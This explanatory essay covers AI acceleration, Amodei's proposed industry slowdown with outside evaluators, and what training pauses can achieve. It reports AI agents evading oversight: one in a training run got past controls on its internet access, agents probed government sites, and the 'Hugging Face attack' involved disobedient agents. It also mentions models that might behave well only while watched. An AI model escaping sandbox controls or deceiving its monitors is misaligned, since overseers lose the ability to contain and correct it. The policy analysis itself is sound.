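When AI systems help build better AI systems, progress may speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Suppose that AI capability doubles in twelve months, and that each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If officials take six months to correct an error, capability at first grows by about 40 per cent in that time. Three years later, after five doublings, it grows sixfold in six months. Officials who adjust to the latest reading could not control growth that fast, even though the same response time was enough at the start.

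Progress need not accelerate so smoothly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be fastest in mathematics and computing and slower where researchers need long experiments, as in drug development. AI research also needs chips and power stations, which take time to build. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the acceleration has begun. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another of his kind.

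In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down because of the growing part that AI plays in building AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as disobedient as those in the attack but more capable could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make the models safer.

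Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show deception and attacks that researchers can study. If he is right that this is new, a delay would be more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

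His plan lets training continue. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the same access as its own employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

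How much time the plan gains depends on who takes part. Suppose the leading company is 18 months from a dangerous capability and its nearest rival is 24. If the leader halves its speed, it gets there in 36 months, but the rival still gets there in 24. The world gains six months, the length of the leader's head start. It gains more if the rival has been progressing by copying the leader. Narayanan and Kapoor think that rival states can match the best models within months. If they are right, a slowdown confined to democratic countries would also gain only months, and gaining Amodei's year or two would require the global agreement that he admits may be much harder to reach.

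Chief executives of competing companies were unusually supportive. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators, and said companies could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators but wanted open models to thrive and no handful of organisations to control AI. The investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the idea to his own plan for a standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

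Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because a company near the front might gain from rules that slow the companies behind it. The suspicion counts more against Amodei's proposal for agreed limits, which the leading companies would help to write, than against his proposal for evaluators, which would let outsiders check what Anthropic does. China's objection is harder to overcome. A government that sees a slowdown as a way to preserve America's lead will want evidence that American companies have slowed down too, and it may not trust evaluators chosen by those companies.

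### What a training pause can stop

OpenAI had already paused some of its own work. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 it stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked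 the pause to earlier incidents in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company under intense competition can stop its most valuable work within days, something people often doubt when they discuss slowing AI down. OpenAI still released Astra in early September despite the pauses. They also show that a short stop achieves little by itself, because a new failure followed soon after work resumed. OpenAI may have needed more time, different safeguards or both. Outsiders cannot tell which from the length of the pause, but evaluators inside the company might.

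Stopping training does not recover data that agents have copied or erase a technique that rivals have learned. The August pause also did not close the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal, which stayed open until the agency took the portal offline in September. A pause covers only the company that makes it, so every rival model keeps running.

A pause in training limits an error without repairing it. It gives people time to fix a problem after they notice it. A pause is most valuable before a model has left the company's computers, because the developer can still delete a dangerous model that nobody has copied. Once customers, thieves or rivals have the model, the power to stop training matters much less.

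### Where slowness has no substitute

People can shorten delays that come from procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. A legislature could shorten the notice period, but not the years that an illness takes to appear or that a child spends at school.

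Testing a technology on more people does not always make up for testing it for less time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time. A country might try AI tutors in one town for ten years and in every school for one year. Neither trial would show what it is like to live in a country where nearly every adult learned from an AI tutor. Later evidence can also change how earlier results are understood, for instance if it turns out that pupils got high test scores only with the tutor beside them.

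Other safeguards can sometimes replace a slow rollout. A country adopting AI tutors could keep a fifth of its schools as they are, so that it has teachers to return to and pupils to compare with those who use the tutors. Going slowly is essential only when people cannot get evidence sooner, cannot confine the harm and cannot restore what they had. AI tutors do not seem to meet all three conditions, but a self-spreading AI agent that nobody can shut down would.

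The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nobody could learn from the first mistake, so people have to foresee the danger and act in advance. His argument sets a limit on Popper's method, which assumes that somebody survives each error and is able to correct it.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, fifty years without one rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 6 per cent a year. People can study the few cases of other rare events, but no one would be left to study a catastrophe of this kind.

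People can still learn from smaller failures that resemble the large one. The Hugging Face attack did little lasting damage and taught AI companies a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such learning when they say that a badly behaved system would fail earlier, less important tests. Their argument is weaker if a system behaves well only while it is watched or too weak to gain from misbehaving. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that researchers can examine a model's internal workings. If an error cannot be undone, this method has to work before the first serious attempt, and nobody can yet say how reliable it is.

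Some irreversible steps can be delayed with little loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now without wide approval. Nobody could catch a probe travelling near the speed of light, but the stars will still be there if humanity takes another century to decide. *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to government. It argues that because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, governments should now build the capacity to respond to many different outcomes.

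Delaying AI itself has a greater downside. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive would kill about 1,300 times as many people as a year's delay. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than one in 1,300.

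Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Astronomers used measurements to estimate that an asteroid had a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, while estimates of the danger from AI are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the danger is below one in 1,300. The calculation still shows that supporters of a delay have to explain how the extra year would lower the risk. If nobody improved the safeguards during that year, just as many people would die because of the delay, and the world would be no safer.
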